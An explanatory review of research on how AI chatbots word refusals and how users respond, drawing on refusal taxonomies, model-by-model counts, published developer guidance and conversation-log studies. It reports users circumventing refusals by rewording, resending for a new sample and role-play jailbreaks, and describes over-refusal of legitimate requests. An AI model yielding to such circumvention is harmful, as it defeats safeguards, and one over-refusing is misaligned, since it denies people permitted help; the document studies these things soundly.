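# Should AI refusals appeal to harm, rules or legal consequences?

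## What reasons can a refusal give?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to what a user types. Developers train these models to turn down some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon or help with breaking into somebody's account. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or the central part of the request.

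A refusal that gives no reason is a bare refusal. Other refusals cite the damage the act would do to someone (a harm appeal), the policy of the developer or the platform (a rule appeal), or the law, perhaps with a warning that the user may get caught and punished (a legal appeal). Developers have some control over which kind of refusal users see, and their choice could affect whether a refused user drops the plan, rewords the request until something gets through, or carries on without the chatbot.

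Nobody seems to have randomly given chatbot users one of the three reasons and then tracked what they did. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related subjects, such as warning messages, reminders of rules and moral persuasion, and it is unclear how far those findings apply to chatbots.

### One request, five refusals

Suppose a user wants to read the private messages on a partner's phone without the partner finding out, and asks a chatbot how.

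| Kind of refusal | What the model might write | Who set the limit | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Unstated | Unstated |
| Inability | "I have no access to other people's phones." | Nobody; the tool falls short | Nobody; the request may be fine |
| Rule appeal | "My guidelines don't allow me to help with getting into someone else's messages." | The developer | Nobody in particular; the user has run into a policy |
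| Harm appeal | "Your partner hasn't agreed to this. It would take away their privacy, and finding out could hurt them badly." | The model, on the partner's behalf | The user, who would do the hurting |
| Legal appeal | "Reading someone's messages without consent is a crime in many countries, and you could be traced and prosecuted." | The state | The user, if they go ahead |

All five refusals withhold the same thing, but each invites a different reply. A user who is told that the model has no access to phones may ask which app does. One who is told about a rule may look for a chatbot with different rules. Users can argue with an appeal to harm ("she's the one who is cheating"), and they can dispute the facts behind a legal appeal, since they may doubt that anyone has ever gone to court over a glance at a spouse's phone. A bare refusal leaves the user to guess the reason, and one easy way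 to test a guess is to ask again in different words.

### Sorting the reasons

The most useful classification comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do to each other with words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that every refusal threatens the other person's "face", the self-image that they want others to respect. The reason given then determines who looks bad. A speaker who pleads inability looks weak, one who cites an outside constraint shifts the blame to whoever imposed it, and one who calls the act wrong blames the person who asked.

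From this they derive four classes:

- Bare: the model gives no substantive reason. "As an AI language model, I cannot fulfil this request" belongs here, because the opening words explain nothing.
- Capacity-based: the model claims to lack the ability, the tools, the information or the kind of personhood that the request calls for.
- Policy-based: the model cites its guidelines, its programming or some other constraint on the system's side.
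- Ethics-based: the model cites harm, impropriety, coercion, illegality or the risk of breaking human law.

The scheme is easy to apply. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, of which 77 were refusals, and agreed on the reason every time. A language model judge matched the final human label on 72 of the 77. The team then used this judge to label 3,200 replies from 16 models.

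The last class, ethics-based refusals, puts "this would hurt your partner" and "you could go to prison for this" under one label. That makes sense for Li and colleagues, who study where the model places the blame, because both sentences blame the act and the person who proposed it. But a study of what stops people needs separate labels for harm and legal appeals, because the first sentence appeals to concern for someone else and the second to self-interest, and a person might respond to only one of them. In one of their worked examples, Claude 3 Sonnet declined to write software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, calling it both unethical and illegal, and the reply was classed as ethics-based. Since that class is also by far the largest in their data, a count of ethics-based refusals is a poor measure of how often models warn of the law.

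*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent for the split. Its taxonomy has 16 categories, built around the difference between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. Legal compliance is a separate category on the "should not" side. So is privacy, which covers private communications whether or not revealing them would be legal. The partner's phone would therefore fall under privacy everywhere, but under legal compliance only in some places. The researchers considered a general category for ethical considerations but dropped it because appeals to ethics appeared mostly alongside the other categories.

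They also stopped trying to make the categories exclusive, because they found that one can nearly always construct a refusal that belongs to several. Li and colleagues label a mixed refusal by the reason closest to the words of refusal. For example, when Llama 2 refused to script a recruiter for a terrorist group, it cited its "programming or ethical guidelines" and only afterwards mentioned illegal and harmful activities, so they labelled the reply policy-based. This method is reasonable for auditing what models write but poor for learning which part of a mixed message had the effect, which requires writing messages that each give a single reason.

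### What comes with the reason

A refusal usually contains more than a no and a reason. The model may also apologise, express sympathy, scold, or suggest an alternative. Li and colleagues record these features separately from the reason, which matters because people easily mistake a rebuke for an appeal to harm.

The kind of reason a refusal gives does not determine whether it rebukes the user. To count as a rebuke, a reply has to present the request or the intent behind it as wrong; naming a forbidden type of content is not enough. In one example, GPT-5.3 declined to give instructions "on how to harm yourself" and pointed to sources of help. The researchers classed the reason as ethics-based and found no rebuke in the reply. In another, Mistral 7B answered a crude question about its anatomy by citing its design, a policy-based reason, and then told the user that such questions were inappropriate.

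Offers of other help also vary. Li and colleagues distinguish an offer ("I can help with something else") from an alternative that the model supplies in the same reply. In the case of the phone, the alternative might be a few sentences on how to raise a suspicion with a partner. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbot guardrails, treats explanation and redirection as separate strategies on a scale from direct refusal to full compliance. The scale also includes partial compliance, in which the model gives general information that nobody could act on and never signals that it is refusing. Users who prefer partial compliance to a flat refusal may be responding to the information or to the absence of an explicit refusal, so their preference is not evidence about reasons. Any comparison of the three appeals has to hold the apology, the tone and the offer of help constant,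 or it will measure the effects of those instead.

### Satisfaction, circumvention and harm

Whether a refusal "works" can mean at least three things, and research on chatbots has mostly measured the least relevant one.

Satisfaction is whether the user finds the refusal acceptable, useful or polite. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 replies from an AI system that refused never, seldom or often, with or without an explanation. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but had no effect when they were frequent. The explanations were about missing or conflicting information rather than harm. People can also like a reply that serves them badly. Participants were happier with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true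 ones.

A user may also attempt circumvention, which means trying again to get the refused content by resending, rewording or disguising the request, or by going elsewhere. Logs of real conversations capture some of these attempts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used a language model to sort 3,046 messages that users had sent immediately after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% escalated to jailbreaks, such as having the model play a character without rules. After replies that complied, the share of jailbreak attempts was 6.5%. A platform that counted all the messages sent after refusals as continued engagement would mostly be counting renewed attempts to get the refused content. These figures cover only the users who wrote back. Those who left may have given up the plan (desistance) or taken it to another model or website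 (displacement), and a single log doesn't show which.

People presumably care most about whether the user goes on to commit the harmful act, in this case reading the partner's messages that night. This outcome can vary independently of the other two. One user may accept a courteous refusal, stop writing to the chatbot, and read the partner's messages anyway. Another may argue with the chatbot for ten minutes and try to jailbreak it, then feel ashamed and leave the partner's phone alone.

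Studies often compare yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether users retry or do harm, with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the event in one group divided by the odds in another. If 200 users get a harm appeal and 100 of them try again, while 200 others get a bare refusal and 150 try again, the odds are 100 to 100, or 1, in the first group and 150 to 50, or 3, in the second. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 3, or about 0.33, where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. (The numbers come from *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*, a tutorial that applies them to hospital patients.) The share of users who tried again was 50% with the harm appeal and 75% with the bare refusal, a difference of 25 percentage points. That is a third fewer people, although 0.33 could be misread as meaning that only a third as many tried again. When the event is common,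 most readers will overestimate the effect if they see only the odds ratio.

### Who gets refused

The same sentence reaches three very different kinds of user, and a chatbot often cannot tell which kind it is talking to.

The misread user wanted nothing harmful. A widow trying to recover her late husband's messages, for example, might type almost the same words as a jealous spouse. Such mistaken refusals are common enough to have a name, over-refusal. Nahar and colleagues report that results on OR-Bench, a test built to measure over-refusal, vary a good deal between families of models. A refusal that appeals to harm falsely accuses the widow, and one that appeals to the law threatens her without basis. She will probably rephrase her request, and she should. Under the definition above, that is a circumvention attempt, and a category for retried and rephrased requests, like the one in Kireyev's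 data, would count it together with everyone else's. A low retry rate may therefore mean that people with legitimate requests are giving up.

The curious user wants to see what the model will do. Kireyev notes that the two public collections of conversations behind *RAW* come from research-adjacent platforms whose users skew toward enthusiasts and testers. Some of the jailbreaking in those logs was presumably for fun. A refusal's reason can't prevent an act that nobody intends, however much it changes the number of retries.

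A determined user treats a refusal as an obstacle. Kireyev found an extreme version of this among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 2023 and early 2024. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty. The user had pressed send again to get a new reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained the refused content. The choice between harm, rules and law seems unlikely to affect someone who responds to a refusal without typing a word. If wording affects harm, it is more likely to do so among people who have an intention but have not settled on it, and an average over all refused users could easily hide that effect.

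### Three theories and what they predict

Deterrence means holding back from an act because one expects to be caught and punished. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its negative consequences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. On this view, an appeal to legal consequences should deter users most, but only if it makes detection seem likely. Saying "this is illegal" adds little for a user who expects to get away with it. An appeal to rules should deter users only if they could lose something by breaking them, such as their account, and an appeal to harm should hardly deter them at all.

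*Flattening the COVID-19 curve* defines persuasion as influencing what people believe and want through reason and emotion instead of force or threats. *Exploring Patients' Intentions for Continuous Usage of mHealth Services* summarises the best-known model of persuasion, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986. In that model, attitudes that people change after thinking an argument through last longer and predict behaviour better than attitudes they change because of surface cues. This favours appealing to harm, which gives the user something to think about after the chat, while appealing to a rule offers no argument about the act. But the user must be willing and able to think about it, and someone who has just been refused may be neither.

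Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened, and it often shows up as anger and counter-argument. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* traces it to a desire for autonomy, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* includes attempted persuasion itself among the threats that trigger it. All three appeals can therefore backfire. A legal appeal is a threat, a harm appeal can sound like a lecture, and a rule can seem arbitrary, although citing one at least passes no judgement on the user. Refusing without giving a reason may not be safer. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats that change their own settings, people reported more anger and more negative thoughts when the change came without a justification.

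## Which reasons do models give now, and what are they told to give?

When chatbots refuse, they usually call the request harmful or wrong and rarely cite a rule. In the best count, Li and colleagues sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the 3,200 replies using the four classes described above. The models refused 2,461 times (77%). They gave an ethics-based reason in 70% of those refusals, no reason in 23%, policy in 6% and inability in 1%.

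### How the count works

The team took 132 of the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that a safe model should turn down, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text, sorted them into 14 types of harm, and each type got at least ten prompts. Elections and weapons therefore count as much as privacy, however rarely people ask about them. The 70% describes this set of prompts, and the share could be quite different among refusals in everyday use. The team kept only prompts that the classifier rated unsafe, so these figures don't cover what a model writes when it wrongly refuses someone like the widow who wants her late husband's messages.

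The panel has only 12 distinct models, because four appear twice, with and without a reasoning mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers. All the replies came through a programming interface. Companies can add further instructions in their own apps, so the wording there may differ.

The labels look fairly reliable. GPT-5.5 did the labelling, and because a model might be biased towards its own company's phrasing, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, from a competitor, label the validation replies as well. The two models' agreement on the reason for refusing was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with the human labels was 0.81. In August 2026 the team also collected fresh replies from 13 of the models, using 262 prompts, about half of them new. The rates of stylistic features, such as apologies, changed by only 3.4 percentage points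 on average. The team did not report this comparison for the reasons themselves.

### Differences between models

The table leaves out the four runs with reasoning switched on. Percentages are shares of each model's refusals.

| Model | Refusals (of 200) | Ethics-based | Bare | Policy-based | With a rebuke | With an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 94% |
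| GPT-5 | 176 | 73% | 23% | 3% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 87% | 9% | 3% | 61% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 89% | 1% | 6% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 159 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 82% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 75% | 5% | 21% | 91% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 141 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 78% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 21% | 77% | 3% | 11% | 0% |
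| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 18% | 68% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 136 | 87% | 7% | 6% | 84% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 75% | 18% | 6% | 72% | 61% |

The overall average mixes two different groups of models. GPT-4o and the two Llama models mostly refused without giving a reason, and they account for 390 of the 567 bare refusals. 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical. Without these three models, the ethics-based share rises to 84% and the bare share drops to 9%.

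Li and colleagues note that the three are older than the rest and suspect that their safety training was cruder. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, since the ethics-based share rose from 8% in GPT-4o to 87% in GPT-5.3. Anthropic's fit it less well. Claude Opus 3, which the team tested separately because it is about as old as GPT-4o, already judged the request in most of its refusals, so the difference may depend more on the company than on the year.

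Appeals to policy were most common in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about one refusal in five. Gemini and Grok also had the most cases in which the provider's filter blocked the exchange before the model produced any text, at 19 of the 200 prompts each. Li and colleagues did not count these cases as refusals, although the user would have received neither an answer nor a reason.

Reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of bare refusals from 18% to 9% in Qwen3-32B but raised it from 9% to 15% in GPT-5.3.

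### Rebukes, sympathy and apologies

Most of the 16 models rebuked the user in more than half of their refusals, and none hedged a refusal with wording such as "I may not be able to do that". The models proposed a different topic or task in 55% of refusals and supplied some safer content in the same reply in 39%.

When Li and colleagues compared types of harm, they measured how often and in what style the models refused, not the reasons they gave. Refusal rates ranged from 95% for violent crimes to 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or financial advice. Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm had the most sympathy, the most apologies and the fewest rebukes, but around 40% of them still contained a rebuke. The researchers find this worrying because people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed, and under British clinical guidance professionals should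 avoid judgement.

That 40% needs careful interpretation because a reply counts as containing a rebuke if it presents the act as harmful. In one worked example, Mistral 7B describes self-harm as destructive before turning to the user's wellbeing. Some distressed people would presumably read that as concern, and others as blame.

Sympathy appeared in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes but only 8% of those about hate. When a prompt asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and suggested seeing a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues read such suggestions as a veiled judgement that the user is ill, which might provoke an argument. But for someone who does have such thoughts, the suggestion could be the most useful sentence in the reply. The study can't show how users respond, because it examined only what models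 wrote. Li and colleagues say they did not test whether different refusals affect users' trust, their shame or their attempts to get around the refusal.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%, though Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of its refusals.

*‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) is a discourse analysis of how the wording of chatbot refusals conveyed attitudes and social relations when apologies were still usual. It found that chatbots apologize first, then turn to what is proper, telling users what is "important" and "not appropriate". On this account the apology is misleading, because it introduces a small moral lesson.

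Later counts suggest that refusals no longer include an apology but keep much of the lesson. In OpenAI's models, apologies disappeared and rebukes became far more common. The broadest kind of lesson, a general principle such as "everyone deserves to be treated with respect", is less widespread than Zappavigna's description might suggest. Li and colleagues found it in 12% of Gemini's refusals and 17% to 25% of those from the Qwen models, but in no more than 4% for any other model.

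### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), covers refusals at length. Two months later, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

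Models are usually told to "safe complete", which means briefly explaining why they can't give a full answer and then helping as far as they safely can. For example, if a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline and offer information on appeals, patient advocates and the hospital's billing office. A flat "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation.

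If the user openly states an illicit purpose, the default changes and the model should simply refuse. In one example, a user says they want to build a bomb and asks for its volume so they can buy enough explosives. The approved reply declines to do the calculation in one sentence, without giving a reason.

As a result, the fullest explanations go mainly to people who probably meant no harm. A good reason might stop a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, but by default that user doesn't get one. OpenAI does let the model add neutral facts about the act's illegality and possible consequences, or suggest alternatives, where appropriate and without shaming the user for asking. For example, the approved reply to someone thinking of joining ISIS effectively makes a legal appeal by mentioning that supporting terrorist organisations is a crime in many places and can have serious legal consequences.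 It then suggests talking to someone they trust. When a user says they want to shoot someone but asks for nothing, OpenAI prefers a reply that responds to the anger over a bare refusal.

OpenAI rules out moralising and says refusals should "never be preachy". In one of its examples, a model asked for racist jokes may say that it doesn't produce content that insults people based on race, but not that it can't in good conscience condone racism and that everyone deserves kindness. In another, "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" is a violation because the tone might come across as judgemental. Models may still cite harm if they do so briefly and focus more on the content than the person. For example, a model refusing to explain how to build a bomb can mention that such instructions could cause real-world harm.

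The model should assume that users have good intentions. If a user wants to make a competitor look bad, it should offer to write about the strengths of the user's own product, rather than accuse the user of planning to spread lies. It must never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense because anyone with a bad purpose could lie, but it also means that the model can't find out which of the three kinds of user it is talking to, and has to choose its words for all of them.

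A refusal should not comment on the assistant or mention that OpenAI trained it, which discourages opening with a rule. If the user then asks why, however, the model should be frank about the policy. In one example, a user who has just heard that there is nothing wrong with reading erotica asks why the model won't help write some. The approved reply explains that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit it, adds that this may change and offers help with the parts that are allowed. It is a violation to refuse to discuss the matter, to argue that the restriction is wise or to give in because the user made a good case. The underlying principle is that the model need not support a prohibition to follow it.

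A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can add its own rules and mark them as confidential, so the user may never learn that a rule exists. In that case, OpenAI would rather the model refuse without explanation than lie. But if a country's law requires the model to leave out something OpenAI would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. This is a legal reason, but it concerns what OpenAI may provide and does not threaten the user.

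All this advice on style has the lowest level of authority in the document, so a business or even the context of a conversation can override it. The ban on helping with illicit acts has the highest level, and nobody can override it. A business could therefore have the model refuse more sternly or legalistically, but could not have it help with illicit acts.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude need not share its reasons for declining if it judges that prudent, but must be open about the fact that it isn't helping. Claude should not give a worse answer while implying that this is its best. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and thinks that being open about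 holding back is a good rule for people too.

The constitution describes this stance as that of a "transparent conscientious objector". A conscientious objector refuses out of personal conviction, so "my guidelines don't allow it" would be an odd reason for one to give. OpenAI's model, in the erotica example, is closer to an employee who applies a policy without saying whether it is a good one. If the documents determined the wording of refusals, we would expect Claude to appeal to ethics and OpenAI's models to refuse without moral judgement.

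### Do the models do as they are told?

OpenAI writes that its models have preferred safe completions to flat refusals since GPT-5, and the counts partly support this. GPT-4o supplied alternative content in 7% of its refusals and GPT-5 in 66%. In GPT-5.3 the figure fell to 39%, while the share of refusals that offered other help had risen from 52% to 85%. The newer model seems to have shifted towards offering help rather than providing it.

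The fall in apologies may be deliberate too. Li and colleagues wonder whether it is a design choice or a side effect of training. OpenAI's instructions discourage apologising more than once in a given context and using phrases such as "unfortunately I can't" and "I regret to inform you". This suggests a design choice, at least at OpenAI. But many of the approved replies in the same document begin with "Sorry", and a model that closely imitated them would apologise in far more than 4% of its refusals.

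Practice and instructions differ most on preaching, which OpenAI bans. Rebukes appeared in 4% of GPT-4o's refusals and 61% of GPT-5.3's. Not every rebuke breaks OpenAI's rule. The approved reply to a request for an ISIS recruitment pamphlet calls such material "harmful and unsafe", which the coding scheme would probably count as a rebuke. GPT-4o also had little room to preach, because it rarely wrote more than a sentence. Still, a model can give a moral reason without scolding. GPT-5.3 did so in at least 26% of its refusals, since 87% gave an ethics-based reason and 61% contained a rebuke.

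An earlier audit, *SpecEval* (2025), had more favourable results. It tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's principles and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did relatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals, though this would not be much of an achievement for GPT-4.1 if it refused as tersely as GPT-4o did. The audit also predates GPT-5.3 and Anthropic's 2026 constitution.

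Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons for refusing, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave a reason in 96% of its refusals. This may be because the permission is meant for rare cases in which an explanation would be dangerous, or because training has made explaining a habit.

Policies may play a large part in refusals even though models rarely cite them. Anthropic may give Claude extra guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and OpenAI acknowledges that the public version of its document may leave out details. A reply that mentions only harm can therefore come from a model that is also following a written rule. Despite the contrast between the objector and the employee, the two companies' models from early 2026 give users nearly the same mix of reasons. GPT-5.3 appealed to ethics in 87% of its refusals and to policy in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% and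 to policy in 4%.

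## How do users react when a chatbot refuses?

Most users leave after a chatbot refuses their opening request. In the main part of Kireyev's data, chatbots refused 22,242 opening requests, and the user wrote again in the same conversation only 3,046 times, or about 14%. These figures don't show how many of the other 86% left because of the refusal, since many people also leave after getting what they asked for. Measuring the effect of a refusal requires comparing these users with others who asked for the same thing and got it.

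### One prompt, two outcomes

Kireyev makes this comparison using the chance variation in chatbots' responses. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. For example, ten conversations in the logs begin with the same request to GPT-4-Turbo, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. An AI company could also set up the comparison by refusing at random, but then it would have to answer dangerous requests at random too.

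If chance alone decides who gets a refusal, any difference in what users do next must come from the refusal. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Kireyev keeps the conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for violent, sexual and other risky content. Harmless messages score close to zero, and models rarely refuse them.
2. A language model labels the first reply as a refusal or not. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message.
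3. Software turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and Kireyev adds the moderation score. Prompts with similar numbers ask for similar things.
4. A statistical model uses these numbers to predict how often the refused users would have continued if they had received an answer. The gap between this prediction and what they did is the effect of the refusal.

The effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], where T = 1 means the model refused, and Y is 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. Y(1) is what the user does after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused user, so the method has to predict it.

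According to the statistical model, one of the nine users who didn't get their episode had a 29% chance of continuing after an answer. This user left, so the conversation counts as 0 − 0.29 = −0.29. Averaging these differences over all refused conversations gives a first estimate.

The predictions may be wrong, so Kireyev corrects them using the conversations in which the chatbot answered. Each of these gets a weight of e/(1 − e), where e is the estimated chance of a refusal, so prompts that were likely to be refused count most. For the one user who got the episode, e was about 0.5 and the weight about 1. The predicted chance of continuing was 37%, but this user left as well. That suggests the predictions were too high and slightly reduces the estimated loss.

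These findings assume that the 1,025 numbers capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. But the numbers might miss some quirk of style that affects whether a model refuses, and people who write that way could also be quicker to leave. Kireyev calculated that overturning the result in six of the 13 main estimates would take a hidden factor that more than triples the odds of a refusal.

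Among users of Koala-13b, an early open model, the share who continued was 21 percentage points lower after refusals than after answers. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does, so a platform that looked only at the raw gap would greatly overestimate the effect of its refusals.

### How many users a refusal drives away

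Kireyev studied 15 models in conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a similar public collection, WildChat. Four models appear in two sets of conversations each, so there are 19 estimates, 13 of which were precise enough to interpret. The last column gives the range of effects compatible with the data.

| Model | Conversations | Change in share who write again (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
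| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
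| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by 3 to 17 percentage points. These drops are large relative to the share who continue at all. For GPT-4-Turbo in late 2023, Kireyev's figures imply that about 28% of the refused users would have written again after an answer, but only about 14% did after the refusal.

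The other six estimates can't be told apart from zero, but not all of them are evidence that refusals are harmless. The interval for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts includes a loss of 11 points. The estimate for GPT-4.1-mini is very precise and near zero, but by the same arithmetic fewer than 2% of its users continued whether or not they got an answer, so refusals could drive very few users away. Kireyev suggests that the null result for Llama-13b, the only model without chat training, fits the idea that safety training creates the aversion. This is shaky, because relabelling the refusals with a different classifier produced a small loss for that model too.

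GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception, with users sending more messages after refusals than after answers. Many people in its log sent nearly the same prompt repeatedly. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, this difference fell from 8.2 to 1.9 points.

The same model can also lose different amounts for refusing. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in the sample of risky prompts. Presumably people who often make risky requests are more used to refusals. Whatever the reason, a company can't use somebody else's study to determine how many points its own chatbot would lose by refusing.

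Kireyev compared refusals by length but not by the reason given, although the method could in principle compare reasons too. Short refusals by GPT-4-Turbo in late 2023 caused a drop of 16.6 points, and long ones a drop of 9.6. Longer refusals have more room for a reason, an apology or an offer of help, any of which might encourage people to stay. But the intervals for the two estimates overlap, and the model may have written longer refusals to different kinds of prompts.

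These logs are also old, running from April 2023 to July 2025. The typical refusal by GPT-3.5-turbo was 62 characters long, which leaves little room for an explanation, and GPT-4o mostly refused without a reason too. Much of the evidence is therefore about unexplained refusals, and people may react differently to the moral explanations that have since become standard.

Kireyev treats losing a user as a bad outcome, as a business would. When the aim is to prevent harm, it may be a good one. If the jealous spouse closes the chat and goes to bed, the refusal has worked about as well as it can.

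### What the others send next

Among the users in Kireyev's data who wrote again, escalation was about three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. Escalation here covers manipulation and threats as well as role-play meant to get around the rules, so some of these users may just have been venting.

Retries made up 58% of messages after a refusal and 83% after an answer, but these figures aren't comparable because retries after an answer include refinements, such as asking for a shorter version. Only the figures for escalation and complaints can be compared fairly. Complaints rose from 1% of messages after an answer to 8% after a refusal. Just 10% of messages after a refusal introduced a new topic.

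Out of every 100 refusals, about 86 ended the conversation. The user asked again after 7, escalated after 2 and sent an empty message after another 2. The remaining 3 led to other reactions, such as complaints or new topics. On this count, only about one refusal in nine led to a visible attempt to get the content anyway.

### Trying again in a new conversation

That count is too low, because people who leave a conversation can open another one. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) followed users across conversations. It took 275,635 WildChat prompts that asked for a story and linked those with largely overlapping text into 24,291 series. When a prompt closely matched an earlier one, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation 94% of the time. At least for people who ask for stories, ending a conversation is very weak evidence that they have given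 up.

The team then checked how often users resent the same sensitive prompt within two hours. After a refusal, 17% of the next prompts were resends, against 8% after an answer. The comparison is within the same users, so the gap isn't just due to stubborn people getting more refusals. People resend a prompt after an answer because they want another version of the story, and a similar habit probably accounts for part of the 17% too, so the refusal itself seems to add about 9 percentage points.

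The 17% figure includes only refused users who resend the same text, not those who noticeably change the wording, so the total share who try again must be higher.

The team also found that when a series contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt 83% of the time. Most of these users had not yet been refused in that series, but they expected a refusal and tried to prevent it. This is consistent with Kireyev's finding that escalation triples after a refusal, because Kireyev counted only second messages, which excludes jailbreaks that open a conversation.

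However, the 83% may be somewhat too high. Deshmukh and colleagues linked prompts whose opening text was similar. If a user got a refusal and then added a long preamble to the same request, the new prompt might no longer resemble the old one and would count as the start of a new series. Some of the jailbreaks that seem to start a series may therefore have been replies to a refusal.

Users also persist for reasons other than refusals. Many who asked for sexually explicit content just wanted a lot of stories. Series with such content were 1.78 times as long as the same users' other series. Among series without a refusal, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as long.

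### How much could wording change?

These numbers put a rough limit on what a better-worded refusal could achieve. If ideal wording made users no more likely to resend a prompt after a refusal than after an answer, resends would fall from 17 to about 8 in every 100 prompts. A realistic improvement would achieve part of that 9-point drop. An explanation that changed the user's mind could reduce resends further, because someone who has given up on a request wouldn't resend it even to get a second version, but changing someone's mind would be hard to do in a sentence or two.

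The limit is tighter for jailbreaks, because the reason given in a refusal can't influence users who tried a jailbreak before seeing it. If about 83% of first attempts within a series come before any refusal, better wording could prevent at most 17 of every 100. Wording might still matter over a longer period, because many of these users presumably learned from earlier refusals to open with a jailbreak, but nobody has followed users for long enough to tell.

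We can't assume that these limits apply directly to the jealous spouse. About 44% of the story prompts were sexually explicit, and the people who wrote them probably felt that they were harming nobody, so an appeal to harm gives them little reason to stop. Someone about to hurt a particular person might be easier to dissuade, or much harder.

### Choosing a model that refuses less

Users can also take a request to another company. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this with data from LMArena, a site where people enter a prompt, see replies from two chatbots and pick the better one. They estimated a statistical model of how users decide whether to write a risky prompt and which reply they prefer, given that either chatbot might refuse.

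Proprietary models gave better replies than open-source models and had larger market shares, but they refused more often. According to the analysis, these refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose that advantage and the market could become more concentrated.

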